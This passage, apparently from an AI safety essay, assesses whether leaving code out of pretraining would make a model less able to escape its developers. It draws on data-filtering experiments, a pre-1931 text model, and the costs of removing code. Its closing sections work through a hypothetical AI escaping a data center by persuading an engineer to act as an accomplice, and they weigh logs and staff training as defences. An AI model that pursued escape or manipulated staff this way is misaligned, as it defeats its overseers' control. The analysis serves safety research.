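| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 30-fold (medicine, whole documents removed) | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 7,000-fold (medicine, words removed) | 8.1 years | 5.5 years | 3.8 years |

The tenfold row corresponds to the invented if-then ability, provided the model stays the same size and only the amount of data grows.

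There are good reasons to doubt that the 7,000 figure would apply to code. Medicine is full of arbitrary facts. Programming has many too, such as the names of commands and libraries, but much of it is logic. A model that has learned mathematics and step-by-step instructions from ordinary text already has part of what it needs to program.

A model can also practice programming without human examples. Once it writes a few programs that run, training with verifiable rewards can build on them. Medicine has nothing comparable, because nobody can test a million treatments overnight. The developer would have to withhold both the code and this later training, which is one of the main sources of recent progress in AI.

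The slowdown also measured text prediction, not practical skill. A model with a 7,000-fold slowdown in predicting code might be useless at programming, or it might just be unfamiliar with the usual style.

Two considerations suggest a longer delay. The slowdown grew with model size in the medical experiments, so it might be even greater for the largest systems. A filter could also identify most code accurately, because code looks very different from prose. Tutorials and forum discussions would be harder to classify, because they explain programming in ordinary sentences. Petty and colleagues suspect that their code data included prose in comments and that their web text still contained some code.

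### Teaching a model from 1930 to program

A model trained on nothing about computers provides a more direct test of whether the gap would last. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. It also describes a "modern twin" trained on recent web pages, with the same design and amount of compute.

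They then tested a series of such pairs of models, at several sizes, on the programming problems from HumanEval. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were single-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most impressive case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

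That falls far short of the skill needed to escape a data center. It suggests that a model of this size can't learn much programming from a handful of examples, though it seems to have some idea of how to reverse an operation. The much larger systems of 2026 might do better, and an agent could read a whole manual rather than a few functions. But the experiment removed far more than code. Text from before 1931 doesn't explain what a computer is, and old scanning software had garbled many of the pages. Some later text had also leaked in, since the model knew something about the United Nations.

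The 1930 model performed similarly to its twin on tests of language understanding and numeracy. It was weaker on knowledge, but excluding questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. This fits the idea that language ability could develop more or less normally without code. Levine and colleagues didn't test whether their model understood people, although they taught it conversation partly from etiquette and letter-writing manuals.

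#### What further training restores

A Hugging Face user called ricdomolm then trained the 1930 model to work as a software engineer. The training data consisted of 100,000 recorded attempts at software tasks, according to the model card for *talkie-1930-coder*. In five runs on 446 real software-repair problems, the model solved between 16 and 23 per run, an average of 4.48%. Its modern twin, *talkie-web-coder*, averaged 5.75% after similar training, according to its page.

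The difference is about six problems out of 446. The twin was far better at programming before this training, so the training seems to have closed most of the gap left by almost a century of missing text. This weakens the case for the proposal, because it suggests that anyone with the model's weights and a good set of examples could undo much of the proposal's effect.

Both scores are very low, however. The two models may have solved mainly the easiest repairs, which need only a little practice, and the twin's deeper knowledge might show only on hard problems. The result also comes from one user's project, and the two training runs may have differed in ways that the pages don't describe.

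Experiments with obscure programming languages show more clearly which teaching methods work best. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) taught existing models languages such as Gleam, for which there was almost no training data. Fine-tuning on pairs of requests and programs helped more than examples in the prompt, and continued pretraining on code files and documentation helped even more. These models already knew other programming languages, so their task was much easier than the 1930 model's. For the proposal, the ranking implies that access to the weights is a greater threat than access to a manual, so a developer who leaves code out of training has another reason to keep the weights secret.

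### The price of leaving code out

A system trained without code would also be a worse assistant at tasks unrelated to software. To search the web or book a flight, an agent writes a tool call, which is short structured text that another program carries out. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) points out that the punctuation in these calls, such as curly brackets, colons and quotation marks around short names, is extremely common in code and rare in prose. A small model trained mainly on prose gives these symbols a low probability at every step.

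Small errors add up, as they do in a long proof. If a call needs 20 such symbols, a model that gets each symbol right 99.5% of the time completes about 90% of its calls, while a model that gets each symbol right 90% of the time completes only about 12%.

Later training could probably fix the format. Petty and colleagues had models practice on formulas before the test, and those that had trained on more code were hardly any better at balancing brackets. But learning to write tool calls also teaches a model a little programming. Few people would buy an assistant that can't use tools at all, so the developer would have to decide how much programming to allow.

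In the ablations, models trained on ordinary text without code lost less than 10% in reasoning compared with models trained on a good mixture of text and code. The loss might be much larger today, because the models in those studies didn't work through long problems, and current systems get much of their skill at doing so from training on tasks that a program can grade. Without programming tasks, developers would have to rely mostly on mathematics, and they couldn't use Lean to check the proofs.

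Commercial pressure favors training on code. Aryabumi and colleagues note that code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. A company whose models couldn't program would lose income and fall behind in building the next system, while everyone would share the safety benefit.

A developer that trained its model without code might not get even that benefit if its rivals kept training theirs on code. A model that can't program could send a request to one that can, just as a manager who can't program can hire a contractor. To prevent this, the developer would have to block access to every coding assistant as well as to programming manuals. An agreement among all the leading developers would help, but they would also have to deal with the capable programming models that anyone can already download.

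Developers might more readily accept a narrower filter. They could keep ordinary software engineering in the training data and either remove material about breaking into computer systems or confine that material to a removable module, as Roland and colleagues did on a small scale. But finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. In the medical experiments, filtering did the most damage to closely related subjects, and no subject is closer to hacking than debugging. The narrower filter would also do little to slow automated AI research.

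### Better with people than with machines

If the proposal worked, the resulting system would understand people at least as well as ordinary adults do but would be very bad with computers. Whether it would be safer than a system with the hypothesized profile depends on how it would try to escape.

A system that can program may need only for a person to make one careless mistake, such as clicking on the wrong link. One that can't program needs an accomplice who has access to the right computers, keeps quiet about the plan, and does the technical work competently. Suppose that each system has a 5% chance of persuading a given engineer to do what it needs. If the accomplice then has a 30% chance of keeping quiet and a 50% chance of doing the work successfully, the system that can't program has a 0.75% chance of success (0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5), compared with 5% for the system that can.

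The advantage of leaving out code disappears if social ability keeps rising while programming ability stays the same. With a 50% chance of persuading the engineer, the same calculation gives 7.5%. Leaving out code therefore makes escape less likely only while the system is not too good at persuading people, and it doesn't limit that skill. Current systems already persuade strangers by text better than elite debaters, so they may soon be too persuasive for leaving out code to help. But getting an engineer to betray an employer is much harder than changing someone's opinion about a policy, and nobody has measured how well AI can do it.

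Defenders also have better tools against software attacks than against manipulation. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers can repair every copy. A company can train its staff to recognize one kind of deception, but it can't guarantee that they will learn the lesson, and it has to train each new employee. A log shows exactly which files a program changed, but a manipulative conversation may look like good advice. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about human models applies fully here, because reviewers would have to judge the system mainly by what it told them.

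The case for leaving code out of training is stronger when the concern is the speed of AI research. A persuasive system that can't write a training program may talk a laboratory into giving it more resources, but people would still have to do the engineering, at human speed. Other laboratories would have to leave out code too, because a single system trained on it could do the engineering for everyone.
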